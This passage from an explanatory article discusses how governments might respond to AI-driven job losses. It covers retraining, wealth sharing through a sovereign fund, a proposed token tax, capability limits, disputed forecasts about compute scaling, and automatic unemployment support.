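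The last-mile article recommends retraining people for tasks that AI won't automate soon. That advice is harder to follow given the MIT study, which found few written tasks that are clearly safer than others. Retraining would have to prepare people for physical or face-to-face work, or for jobs in which they direct and correct AI. At Brookings, Thompson suggested that schools might teach writing more as an editor practises it, with students learning to decide what a piece should focus on and to send it back when it goes wrong.

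Retraining also doesn't help if people in general earn less from work. Thompson worries that in the long run more of the economy's income will go to whoever owns the AI systems. Monthly government payments could make up for lost wages, but Thompson fears that the owners would gain enough political power to undermine the payments. Thompson is therefore more open to giving people a share of the wealth, perhaps through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The last-mile article also suggests competition policy, since one company could come to dominate an industry's AI services.

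Because regulation is slow, Thompson proposes basing it on where AI is heading rather than on its latest abilities. But that direction is disputed, because MIT FutureTech and Anthropic's Kaplan disagree about how much progress depends on computing power. Thompson said that scaling up the leading models further would become unaffordable within three to seven years. A government that planned for a slowdown around 2030 would be badly prepared if better algorithms kept AI improving quickly.

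People who expect faster change tend to favour measures that don't require knowing which jobs will go first. Amodei has suggested a "token tax", under which AI companies would give the government a small share of their revenue each time someone uses a model. This could raise money quickly if AI spread fast, and would cost little if it didn't. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed common limits on AI capability for safety reasons, which would also give workers more time to adjust. But such limits would delay the benefits of AI as well as the harm, so they are harder to justify on employment grounds alone.

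Governments could also make unemployment support expand automatically when job losses rise, which would help whether change is slow or fast. They would need timely statistics to do this. The last-mile article calls for better labour-market data. Meng and Chen's study, for example, appeared in November 2026, but its detailed industry figures end in December 2025.
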